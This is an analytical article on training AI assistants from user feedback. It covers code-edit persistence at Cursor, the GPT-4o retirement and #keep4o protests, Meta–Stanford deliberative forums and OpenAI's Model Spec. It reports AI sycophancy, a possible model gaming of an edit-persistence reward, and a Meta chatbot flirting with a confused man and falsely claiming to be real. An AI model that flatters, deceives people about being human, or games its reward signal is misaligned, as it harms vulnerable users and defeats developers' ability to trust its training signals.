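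Some faults in code are just as well hidden. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives examples of small errors that leave an answer reading naturally. One reverses an instruction to proceed with an installation only if the user is an administrator, so that it proceeds only if the user is not. A programmer who tried code with this error from an ordinary account would see the installation succeed and might keep the edit. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour. If someone exploited the flaw a month later, Cursor could by then have released more than 140 newer versions, all descended from one that had earned a reward for the insecure code. Most of the harm might also fall on the people who use the finished software, who had no part in the decision to keep the edit.

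A programmer may also notice a fault and keep the edit because fixing it would be tedious. A kept edit therefore shows that its visible faults bothered the programmer less than fixing them would have. Programmers will fix even a small fault in a two-line edit, but they may keep a clumsy design that is spread over twenty files. The median CursorBench task changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two well-known public benchmarks, so large edits are a normal part of the work. A model could in principle raise its persistence rate by making edits that are harder to remove. Cursor has not reported this, but a rising persistence rate alone would not be enough to tell whether edits had become better or just harder to remove.

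Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as Composer takes on longer tasks, because users will judge a complete outcome instead of a single edit. That is plausible when the outcome is easy to see, such as a web page's layout. But a complete outcome also contains more code to inspect. In *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, Smith (2026) describes verification as an increasingly serious bottleneck in AI-powered software development. If programmers check less of the code to keep up, their decision to keep it becomes weaker evidence that it is good.

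### How much a reaction reveals

Even when programmers can judge a suggestion, whether they accept it depends partly on their habits and on what they are doing at the time. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that accepted suggestions tended to be those shown to developers and in projects with high past acceptance rates. In *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025), the strongest predictor was whether the developer had recently accepted other suggestions, and people typing fast without pauses were less receptive. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) reports that better timing alone cut the number of model calls per accepted suggestion by roughly 75%.

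Some of this may still reflect quality, since good suggestions probably come in runs when the task is easy. A large enough A/B test also spreads users' habits evenly across its groups, so they add noise without favoring either version. But random assignment can't correct an error that most users share, such as overlooking a security flaw.

Users also give feedback in words, by correcting the assistant or rephrasing a request. The dissatisfied follow-ups that Cursor counts are an example. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied such messages in two public collections of chatbot conversations. In longer conversations, more than half of the later user messages contained feedback, most of it negative. Praise was rare, and it was sometimes misleading because users tended to praise a model for going along with an improper request.

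The researchers then tested whether complaints could improve a model. They had a stronger model rewrite the answers users complained about, either using the complaint or from scratch, and trained two small models on the rewrites. On a benchmark of 80 short questions, training on the rewrites that used the complaint gave better scores in three of four comparisons. On longer and harder questions, it gave worse scores in all four, in one case 31.8 instead of 51.7. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow explicit instructions less closely.

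Don-Yehiya and colleagues reply that the feedback is useful but that the usual evaluations miss its value. They gave models a faulty answer to revise, with or without the user's complaint. On real conversations, the complaint raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. They then asked an AI judge to compare the two revisions in cases where only the one that used the complaint had fixed the problem. The judge preferred the fixed answer in 34% of the large model's cases and 54% of the small one's. Liu and colleagues had also relied on AI judges, so their results may understate how much users' complaints help.

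The size of the benefit is uncertain, though, because another AI model judged whether each problem had been fixed, and on the real conversations its judgments agreed only weakly with a human check. The experiment also revised single answers and did not train a model on them. Still, it supports the main argument for learning from users, which is that they notice faults an automatic judge overlooks. It also suggests that much of the value of their feedback is in what they write, which a company loses when it counts a complaint only as another dissatisfied follow-up.

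Many complaints apply only to some users. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to pick out the feedback that should apply to all future users with the same question, and it selected only 47.9%. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has given useful feedback, but a model trained on it would give vegan recipes to people who want meat. Programmers differ in similar ways, and Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations or types of work. Such a version could learn a team's conventions from the edits the team keeps, but it could also learn the team's bad habits, since a team that routinely overlooks insecure code would keep that too.

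## The demand to bring GPT-4o back

In April 2025, vocal users got OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered them. On August 7, the company made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed the older models, but vocal users got it to bring GPT-4o back that month. GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. One student told Altman that it was "wearing the skin of my dead friend." Yet a Stanford psychiatrist who helped compare the two models told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems.

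Users complained as explicitly as they had in April, but this time many of them wanted the more flattering model.

### What OpenAI restored, changed and retired

OpenAI removed GPT-4o without the usual notice, as Willison pointed out, and reopened users' old conversations in GPT-5. After a day of protest, Altman announced that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o. In the same post, which Willison reproduced, Altman wrote that the company "will watch usage" to decide how long to offer it. On August 12, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for all paying users, but not free ones. Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement, according to BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models*.

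Three days later, OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer because users had found the first version "too reserved and professional," according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. The new version would offer small acknowledgments such as "Good question," and OpenAI reported no increase in sycophancy on its internal tests.

Turley declared a "Code Orange" in October, and the accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that he told employees the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen." The same month, Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and that ChatGPT could therefore be more of a friend again.

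OpenAI has also written that "less time in the product is a sign it worked." That is compatible with the memo's goal of gaining daily users, since those users can stay only briefly. But the goal gave OpenAI a commercial reason to give the protesters what they wanted, so its later concessions are weak evidence that their arguments convinced it. The goal in the memo can't explain the first concessions, which came two months before the memo.

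GPT-5.1 followed in November, with a more conversational manner and a wider choice of personalities. In December, OpenAI added separate controls for warmth and enthusiasm. On January 29, 2026, it announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the improvements users had asked for were now in place and that "only 0.1% of users" still chose GPT-4o each day.

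OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice before retiring GPT-4o. According to its *Model Release Notes*, it later gave users of two other old models 30 and 90 days. Business customers could use GPT-4o inside customized versions of ChatGPT until April 3, and OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that software developers can still build the model into other programs through the API. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users tried to build their own replacements. But Wu (2026) notes in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that four days after the retirement, OpenAI also removed the API version that had been updated to match ChatGPT's. The most recent fixed version still available was from November 2024.

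### How many people still wanted it

OpenAI did not say whether the 0.1% was a share of all ChatGPT users or only of those who used it on a given day. Fidji Simo, its head of applications, put the number of users at more than 800 million in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, a November 2025 essay. If the 0.1% was a share of that number, about 800,000 people were choosing GPT-4o daily.

Only paying users could choose GPT-4o. If, hypothetically, 5% of users paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it. They also had to select it themselves, because GPT-5 and its successors were the default. From September, as Wu describes, ChatGPT could switch to another model when a conversation turned sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had picked. For some users, those were probably the conversations in which GPT-4o mattered most.

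Even so, 2% would mean that nearly everyone who could have used GPT-4o on a given day used something else. The figure is decent evidence that few people relied on the model. But it doesn't measure how much those people would lose, since it counts someone who opened GPT-4o out of habit the same as someone who relied on it for support during a depression.

### What the protesters argued

Unlike users who press a thumbs-up, the protesters could explain their preferences. Wu collected 61,846 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, from August 2025 to March 2026, and used GPT-4o mini to classify them. About 40% of the posts with enough text to interpret gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes to it.

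| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or an ongoing relationship | 37% |
| Style and quality of its responses | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical values | 25% |
| Personalized help and shared history | 11% |

A post could count under two reasons. The percentages are approximate because only one person has so far checked the software's classification of reasons. That person reviewed 200 posts, and their agreement with the software was only moderate on several categories.

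The most common demand was for accountability. In 46% of the posts with a specific demand, users wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions, take responsibility for their effects or respond to users. In 42%, they wanted access to GPT-4o. Someone may be unhealthily attached to a chatbot and still be right that the company should have given notice before removing it.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) found a similar concern in 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. Posts that described a loss of choice were more likely than other posts to use the language of rights (28% against 15%). "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one user wrote. Lai detected both themes by matching words and phrases, and people who complain about losing a choice will naturally talk about their right to choose, so the link is less surprising than it looks.

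The posts can't show how many users agreed. Wu's came from 6,270 accounts, fewer than one for every 100,000 ChatGPT users, and Lai's from 381. Most people who miss a product never post about it, so the number who shared the protesters' view could be far larger. But people who were indifferent to the change, or relieved by it, had little reason to use the hashtag. The results also depend on which language is sampled. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) examined 150 posts from the first 48 hours and found expressions of attachment in 78% of the Japanese ones and 38% of the English ones.

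The people who complained in April were also self-selected, but their complaint was easier to check because anyone could ask ChatGPT about a soggy cereal cafe and read the answer. If a user says GPT-4o got them through a depression, nobody can verify that by entering a prompt.

### Considered preference or product-made attachment

Some protesters were probably defending something they valued on reflection. For six months, paying users could switch between GPT-4o and its successors, which OpenAI was making warmer, and some still preferred the old model. They had time to think and could compare the models directly, unlike a person reacting to a single answer. Protesters also cared about more than companionship. Lai found attachment in 27% of the early posts and dependence on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks in 13%, with some overlap. One user called GPT-4o a partner in a creative business.

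Many users who wanted GPT-4o back had also heard the arguments against them. In Wu's data, 13% of the posts with a specific demand objected to stigma, such as being called addicted or delusional. These users didn't always hear the strongest version of those arguments. A member of OpenAI's technical staff wrote on X that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned" and that he hoped it would die soon.

The opposing view is that the product had created the attachment that users were defending. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o partly on what users liked and had favored versions that brought them back. That would tend to produce a model that people hate to lose, whether or not it was good for them. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of successive GPT models, cites research on companion apps to support interpreting the protest as "an attachment-driven grief reaction" rather than a rational assessment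 of lost capability. It also cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. Naito argues that such attachment makes later safety changes difficult, and that companies should measure it before it becomes widespread.

Both accounts could be true, even of the same person. Someone can grieve for GPT-4o and also judge correctly that GPT-5 was colder, a complaint OpenAI took seriously enough to change GPT-5. The origin of an attachment doesn't determine its worth, since friendships also grow out of repeated pleasant company. It matters more whether the attachment does the person good, and whether they would still endorse it after learning how the model was trained and spending time away from it.

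Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, came closest to testing the effects of time away. They randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely, by a tenth of a standard deviation, and saw more people in person. Two weeks after the break ended, they were still less lonely and said they were using AI less, although usage records from those who shared them showed no significant difference.

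The study's participants were not the protesters, however. For 84% of them, productivity was the most frequent use, and only people willing to stop using AI for $40 a week could take part, which probably excluded those with the strongest attachments. Participants also gave up every assistant, so the benefits can't be attributed to giving up one especially agreeable model.

Other studies of companion chatbots have had different results. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers assigned some people to talk to a chatbot and others to play word games. Four weeks after the study, 22% of the chatbot group said they had continued their task, compared with 62% of the word-game group. This is evidence against chatbots being habit-forming for people in general, but it doesn't rule out a strong effect on a minority, or on people who seek out a companion.

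*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed people who had sought out an AI companion on the app Character.AI. It found that sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. Only 439 of the 1,182 people in the first survey answered the second, about a year later, and they had chosen to use the app themselves, so other differences between them may explain the result. By the second survey, 108 of the 439 had stopped using chatbots altogether, and people like these could say whether they were glad to have stopped.

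In a direct test, researchers would recruit people who chose GPT-4o every day and pay a random half of them to go without it for a month. They would then explain to both groups how OpenAI had trained the model, have them try it and a successor without labels, and ask which they wanted. The unlabeled trial would help separate a preference for GPT-4o's answers from loyalty to its name.

The researchers would learn more by asking people whether they were glad of the change, and by measuring their sleep, their loneliness and how often they saw other people, than by asking whether they still missed GPT-4o after a month. Whether they missed it would not show whether it had been good for them, because people can miss cigarettes after quitting and can recover from losing a friend.

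The retirement in February 2026 put all of GPT-4o's remaining ChatGPT users in roughly this position, though without a comparison group. Wu, Lai and Naito studied public posts and did not go back to the same people later. Posting under the hashtag declined after the retirement, but users may have accepted the change, given up or left. An imposed ending may also be harder to accept. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of online AI companion communities, found more closure among users who had ended the relationship themselves.

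### What personality settings leave open

With personality settings, a company no longer has to find one style that suits everybody. Users who want blunt answers and users who want encouragement can each get what they want, regardless of which group gives more thumbs-up ratings. According to VentureBeat, the GPT-5.1 presets, which include Friendly, Efficient, Candid and Quirky, change the style of the answers but not the model's capabilities.

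Choosing a preset can also be more thoughtful than rating an answer, because people can do it before they receive any praise. A writer who knows they are easily flattered might select Candid before uploading a manuscript.

The settings couldn't satisfy users who wanted one particular character back. One user quoted by Lai, whose companion was called Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

Someone must also choose the default personality, which people get if they never change their settings. GPT-5 launched with four optional personalities, including a warm one called Listener. OpenAI could have directed the August protesters to a warmer preset, but it changed the default that month and made it more conversational in November and again in January. People who had asked for a choice of their own thus helped change the assistant for other users too. In February 2026 OpenAI made the default's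 tone "more measured and grounded," and in May it made the default more personal, a change that could increase people's reliance on ChatGPT, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026).

Personality settings least protect people who would choose what harms them. An isolated user and a cheerful one may both pick Friendly and get the same personality. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.15% of users sent messages suggesting heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) warns that a warmer chatbot could be dangerous for isolated or vulnerable people.

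One solution is to let users adjust the tone within limits that no setting can change. OpenAI added such a limit to its Model Spec in the month of the Code Orange. The new section, "Respect real-world ties," discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance, and users cannot override it.

The company also tries to separate warmth from sycophancy, which it defined in August 2025 as "excessive flattery that can feel insincere." That definition misses the flattery that users are least able to resist, which is the kind that participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments took for honesty. It would be safer to separate the two by the substance of what the assistant says, since a warm assistant can still tell someone that their business plan will fail.

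Training may not fully separate style from substance. A reward for friendliness could make the model agree with users more often well beyond the Friendly preset, just as the reward for the Nerdy personality spread mentions of goblins beyond that preset. OpenAI would have to test each preset for sycophancy to find out.

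## Meta's and Stanford's public deliberations on chatbots

The people who campaigned for GPT-4o could explain what they wanted, but they had selected themselves. Meta had already tried a method that reduces this problem. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a Community Forum, Meta's name for such events, in which 1,545 adults from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States spent a weekend discussing online how AI chatbots should behave. Some of the questions concerned warmth, intimacy and romance, which are close to what users reward with hearts and return visits.

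### How the forum worked

The forum used Deliberative Polling, a method that Stanford's lab developed. Organizers survey a representative sample, brief the participants, have them talk in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. The method is meant to estimate what the public would think about a question after considering it, which respondents to an ordinary poll may never have done.

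*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that the polling firm YouGov first interviewed 16,344 people, about a third of whom expressed interest in taking part. The organizers invited most of those interested to the forum and assigned the rest to a control group. The 1,108 people who completed the control group's two surveys received no briefing and did not join the discussions.

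Participants received background on 38 proposals and arguments for and against them, all vetted by an advisory committee. They met by video, with software that managed the speaking queue, prompted quiet members to talk and intervened if someone was uncivil. Each group wrote questions for panels of experts with competing views.

Participants then rated most of the proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). They didn't have to agree on a common text, so the result is a tally of individual considered judgments.

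Participants became better informed over the weekend, but many still could not say what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate. The share who could rose from 39.5% to 60.0% in Germany and from 34.0% to 49.6% in the United States, but only from 25.3% to 32.7% in Brazil, where about two thirds still gave a wrong answer or none.

### Warmth without romance

The table gives the share of participants who favored each of six proposals, before and after the weekend.

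| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make chatbots as humanlike as possible, for informed users | 53% → 63% | 53% → 58% | 46% → 62% | 47% → 52% |
| Make them as humanlike as possible, even for uninformed users | 27% → 24% | 17% → 15% | 18% → 19% | 23% → 19% |
| Let them use an informed user's emotional cues to offer support | 64% → 68% | 67% → 76% | 58% → 69% | 55% → 61% |
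| Let them draw out an informed user's deepest thoughts and feelings | 64% → 71% | 56% → 56% | 58% → 66% | 57% → 56% |
| Train them to limit conversations to friendly companionship | 73% → 78% | 78% → 78% | 70% → 77% | 68% → 73% |
| Let informed users use them in any way, including romance | 38% → 38% | 26% → 37% | 30% → 37% | 37% → 37% |

By the end of the deliberations, majorities in every country accepted humanlike chatbots that respond to a user's emotions, provided the user knows about it. But 73% to 78% wanted chatbots limited to friendly companionship.

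The wording may have made some proposals more appealing. In the one about deepest thoughts, the stated purpose was "to offer the greatest potential support." Participants might have answered differently if the proposal had mentioned that a company could use the same tactics to keep people talking.

Deliberation made participants more permissive on some questions. In Germany, support for letting informed users have romantic relationships with chatbots rose from 25.7% to 37.2%. Opposition stayed at about half, while the share who were undecided or in the middle shrank by about as much as support grew. Participants also became more relaxed about disclosure. Before the weekend, 33.6% of the Americans wanted a chatbot to identify itself as a bot in every response. Afterward, 19% did, and more were content with periodic reminders or a single notice at registration.

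Some of the answers are hard to reconcile. In Brazil, 78.2% favored friendly companionship only, yet 63.7% favored letting users interact with chatbots in any way they desired within the law. These shares total 141.9%, so at least 41.9% of the Brazilians must have favored both. They may have meant that chatbots should be only friendly by default and that adults could choose otherwise. But a company couldn't carry out both proposals as written, and the survey didn't require anyone to resolve the conflict, as drafting a rule together would have.

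### What the control group adds

People's answers can change between two surveys for reasons unrelated to a forum, such as news about AI. Chang and colleagues therefore subtract the control group's change from the participants' change:

effect = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before).

Comparing participants with controls makes a large difference to some results. In Brazil, participants' average rating for the use of emotional cues rose by a statistically significant 0.48 points. But the controls' rating rose by 0.49 points, so the change can't be attributed to the forum.

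The German shift on romance does remain after comparison with the control group. Participants rose from 3.77 to 4.31 while controls fell from 4.83 to 4.76, an effect of about 0.6 points. However, the participants started more than a point below the controls and were still below them at the end. If their low starting score was partly due to chance, some of the rise would have happened without the deliberation.

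In Germany, the forum and control groups differed significantly at the start on 13 of 36 proposals, possibly because taking part in the forum required much more effort than filling in a second survey. Across the four countries, 39% of the people invited to the forum took part, while 74% of the control group finished.

Across the four countries, Chang and colleagues made 144 of these comparisons and found 30 significant effects. About seven would be expected by chance. The largest effect was in Brazil, where participants turned against chatbots that use past conversations without telling the user. Most of the significant effects on warmth were toward accepting it. Spanish participants became more favorable to humanlike chatbots when users know they are talking to one, and both Spanish and German participants became more favorable to emotional cues. But Brazilian participants turned further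 against humanlike chatbots when users don't know what they are talking to. In the United States, only four of 36 effects were significant, so much of the change among the Americans may not have come from deliberating. This matters for *DeliberationBench* (2026), which uses the American results, along with those of three other Deliberative Polls, as a standard for judging how language models influence people's views.

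Chang and colleagues reasonably argue that opinions that didn't change are considered judgments too, because participants kept them after hearing the counterarguments. Americans' average rating for friendly companionship went from 7.50 to 7.55, so their support for it probably doesn't depend on being unaware of those counterarguments. An ordinary poll would have given nearly the same answer for less money, but nobody could have known that beforehand.

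An average can stay the same even when people's opinions move in opposite directions. Some groups may also have barely discussed romance, since they had 38 proposals to cover in a weekend. The transcripts might show which arguments participants heard, but *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a study of how opinions change in these events, found no clean match between the forum's transcripts and its survey questions.

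### Why hearts and survey answers differ

When Meta trained its assistant on Love reactions, hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Together with the forum's results, this doesn't show that people reward in private what they reject on reflection. The forum's majorities approved of friendly companionship, and users may have been giving hearts to warm replies of that kind. Any conflict would be over romance, and the count of hearts doesn't show how much of the role-play was romantic.

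The results also come from different people judging different things. Someone who gives a heart is reacting to one reply in a conversation they chose to have. Forum participants judged what chatbots should do for everyone, and about 40% had never used ChatGPT or anything similar. In the United States, chatbot users were 20 to 30 percentage points more favorable than nonusers to letting people use chatbots in any way they like, including for romance. People under 45 were also much more favorable than older people. A company that considered only its users would therefore find more support for romance than the forum did, even if every user had thought carefully about it.

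One person can also give both answers without contradiction. Someone might enjoy flirting with a chatbot and still favor a limit because they worry about a lonely relative. To find out whether reflection changes what people want for themselves, researchers would have to brief users who gave hearts to romantic replies, let them discuss the subject, and ask whether they still wanted such replies.

### What Meta did with the results

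Meta published the results without committing to follow them. In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, Broxmeyer (2024), the company's governance director, wrote that its teams were reviewing the findings because "they can help plan for future work." She listed majority support for humanlike chatbots among the main findings, but not the much larger majority support for limiting chatbots to friendly companionship.

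Meta has since credited the forum with influencing several decisions. *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, last updated in March 2026, lists notifications that tell users about AI and their data, the company's approach to chatbot memory, and a "more neutral user experience" as the starting point for AI agents. The list doesn't include any decision about romance. The claims are plausible, but Meta doesn't describe what it had planned before the forum, so outsiders can't tell whether the participants changed its plans or endorsed them. Meta had commercial reasons to build memory, for example, regardless of the forum.

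Meta is more specific about an earlier forum on bullying in virtual reality. It says the forum played a direct role in the addition of "mute assist," a tool that automatically detects speech in public virtual worlds, and users can at least confirm that this tool exists.

Meta held another forum on chatbots in October 2024, with 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, participants favored humanlike agents that can respond to emotional cues. The lab also announced that Meta would disclose more about how it acts on the results, and that past participants would get calls explaining what the company had done. Meta's page on the 2023 forum partly fulfills the promise of disclosure, but it gives only the findings that Meta used.

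The Reuters report *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, August 2025) describes an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards," which staff and contractors used to decide what chatbots could acceptably do. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document, according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*. The standards allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual." Meta called the passages about children erroneous and removed them after Reuters asked about them, but kept the provisions allowing romantic role-play with adults.

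Nearly two years after the forum, Meta's rules still allowed behavior that about three quarters of participants had wanted chatbots trained to avoid. The standards described what was permissible, not necessarily what Meta preferred, so the company could have trained its chatbots to be more reserved than the rules required. But when Horwitz tested Meta's AI characters that summer, they routinely proposed themselves as love interests unless he firmly rebuffed them, which goes beyond letting adults choose romance.

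Horwitz also describes Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man in New Jersey who was easily confused after a stroke. Although he had never asked for romantic role-play, a Meta chatbot called "Big sis Billie" flirted with him and gave him an address in New York. In March 2025, he fell while rushing to catch a train to meet it and died three days later.

The case also shows a weakness in what the forum's participants had endorsed. They accepted humanlike chatbots on the condition that users are informed, and in every country the most popular option was a single notice at registration. Wongbandue's chat began with a notice that AI had generated the messages, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed it off the screen. When he later asked repeatedly whether the chatbot was real, it assured him it was. A notice at registration would hardly have helped. The proposals in the published tables covered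 how often a chatbot should identify itself, but not whether it could claim to be human.

Current and former employees told Horwitz that the standards reflected Meta's emphasis on engagement. Two of them said that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg scolded product managers in 2024 for being too cautious about digital companions and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on this. If their account is right, managers who wanted to follow the forum on romance would have had to argue from a survey result against what their chief executive wanted.

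### The 2025 forum on AI agents

In November 2025, Meta joined Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash in a forum on AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. Stanford's lab again used Deliberative Polling, with 503 people in India and the United States. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, participants supported using agents for repetitive or low-risk tasks and were cautious about complex medical and financial ones. They were more open to using agents for these complex tasks if the agent protected their privacy and needed their final approval. They also wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent, and preferred agents that adapt to their culture by asking about it instead of guessing from their location or language.

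Some of these findings are easier to act on than a preference for friendly companionship. For example, a company can make an agent ask for approval before it sends money, and anyone can check whether it does.

None of the companies announced a specific commitment to act on the results when they came out. In Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, comments that the participants' views "underscore the importance of our key focus areas." A company can welcome findings in this way without changing anything. Meta wrote that it hoped the forum would serve as "a blueprint for continued discussion and collaboration."

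The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab planned another industry-wide forum for 2026, with more companies. Its *Understanding AI Adoption* describes a symposium the lab also organized for July 2026 to produce guidelines for building safe agents. Many of the listed topics concern what makes people trust AI and what keeps them from adopting it. Answers could make products safer, but they could also help companies gain users.

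### Who chooses the questions

For the 2023 forum, Meta selected the four countries, all of which have many Meta users. Meta begins its Community Forums by choosing a topic that is important, difficult and broad. It then develops the briefing materials with Stanford's lab and other outside experts. This helps protect participants from a slanted account, but it can't make up for questions left off the agenda.

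The forum's published results cover twelve groups of proposals, none of which deals with flattery, training on users' reactions, or whether a company should try to make people use a chatbot more. The results therefore don't directly show what the public would think of the kind of training that produced OpenAI's sycophantic update.

Turnout also limits the results, because only 39% of the people who had expressed interest took part. If a third of the public is interested, the method reaches about 13% of the people it approaches. YouGov weighted the results to match each country's population on traits such as age, gender and education, but this can't fully correct for participants' greater interest in AI or willingness to spend a weekend discussing it. Chang and colleagues are too confident when they call the results generalizable to each country's population. Still, the sample represents the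 public much better than the few users who give hearts.

Even a perfect sample of participants would leave much of a chatbot's manner undecided. Han and colleagues' Love reward model gave a high score to a response that ended, "Take care of yourself and know you're loved." This is friendly and not clearly romantic, so the rule that most participants favored would probably allow it. But the rule doesn't settle whether a chatbot should write this to someone who only wanted help with a tax form, or to someone who talks to it for six hours a day. A forum could address such cases more directly by showing participants pairs of actual replies, as companies do with paid raters, and having them discuss which is better and why.

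## Written norms and public input at OpenAI and Anthropic

Meta published the views of its forum participants, but those views had no formal connection to the rules its chatbots followed. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes Claude, publish the rules for their assistants, and both have asked members of the public to help shape such rules. Their participants worked alone, without the group discussions that Meta and Stanford organized.

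### How a rule reaches a model

To train a model on a published rule, staff commonly collect prompts for which the rule matters. A second model, given the text of the rule, then scores the first model's responses for reinforcement learning. OpenAI also uses deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about the relevant rules before it answers and, despite the name, involves no discussion among people.

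OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation." The company publishes the behavior it wants but not its full training recipe, so readers can't tell from the Spec how much weight the rule against flattery gets when it conflicts with users' ratings. OpenAI also explains why its models don't fully follow the Spec. Training may lag behind a revision or accidentally teach behavior that breaks the rules, and it can't cover every situation that comes up. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in unfamiliar situations.

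OpenAI's staff write the Spec. According to OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, they drew on documents the company already used, research, and advice from specialists for the first draft in May 2024. Any employee can propose a change, dozens have contributed text, and a group from across the company approves the final version. The writers usually aim to describe behavior up to three months ahead of the models' current behavior, so the Spec is partly a record of decisions the company has already made.

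Outsiders can send comments, and OpenAI says it has made many changes in response to public feedback. Staff also revise the text when they find ambiguities in testing, when company policy changes, or when a new product needs new rules. OpenAI announced four revisions between September 2025 and August 2026.

### Flattery and engagement in the Model Spec

In the October 27, 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) instructs the assistant to keep its facts the same however the user phrases the question, and not to change its stance "solely to agree with the user." The assistant also may not tell white lies. For example, if someone who cheated on a girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive them, it may not say it is sure she will. In the August 2026 revision, OpenAI clarified what the assistant should do when a user's question rests on a false premise, a common occasion for sycophancy.

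One example in the Spec gives an acceptable and an unacceptable answer to a user who asks for an opinion of a haiku about eating McDonald's food in a hotel room. The unacceptable answer praises the poem without mentioning that it breaks the traditional pattern of five, seven and five syllables. The acceptable answer mentions this, but only after a paragraph of praise, and then calls the poem "unique and evocative." Some readers would find that answer flattering too. The example shows that the assistant shouldn't leave out a relevant fault, but gives little guidance on how much praise is too much.

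OpenAI assigns each rule a level of authority. The rule against sycophancy is a "user" rule, so a user or a software developer can override it only with an explicit instruction. A poet who wants only praise can ask for it, but the assistant should not infer that wish from the poet's mood. OpenAI also promises that personalization in ChatGPT will not override rules at this level, so choosing the Friendly personality should not by itself permit flattery.

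OpenAI's "Respect real-world ties" rule, added in October 2025, has "root" authority, the highest level. It forbids any relationship with a user that undermines their capacity or desire for human relationships, and forbids the assistant to start flirting. If a user says they are lonely tonight, the assistant may offer to talk, but it may not say it wishes it could hold them. The rule is more specific than the preference for friendly companionship that Meta's forum produced.

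The closest thing to a rule about engagement is another root section, "No other objectives." It bars the assistant from pursuing goals other than those its instructions entail, and its first example of a forbidden goal is revenue for OpenAI. The October text doesn't mention time spent in the product, although its list of examples is open-ended. In March 2026, OpenAI described the same section as a commitment to optimize responses for users' benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site." The company may have added those words in its December revision, or it may consider them implied by the list. Its notes on the later revisions don't mention such a change.

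Either way, someone has to decide which additional time is beneficial, and they can't tell from records of how long people stay. The October wording also covers only the goals an assistant pursues, and does not stop managers from releasing whichever version brings the most people back.

### Comparing the Spec with public preferences

OpenAI had already run pilot studies with about 1,000 people when it revised the Spec in February 2025. According to its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), the studies influenced some changes but did not yet reflect broad perspectives. OpenAI published a fuller account of this kind of work that August.

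OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All of them could read English, but they could explain their views in their own language. They did not read the Spec. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts from imaginary users, on subjects where people disagree about the ideal answer. Participants ranked four possible responses to each prompt, gave their reasons, and rated criteria for a good response. A model had written three of the responses to represent different opinions on how to answer, and the fourth came from GPT‑4o.

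Unlike users in an ordinary chat, participants could see the alternatives and had no personal stake in the answer.

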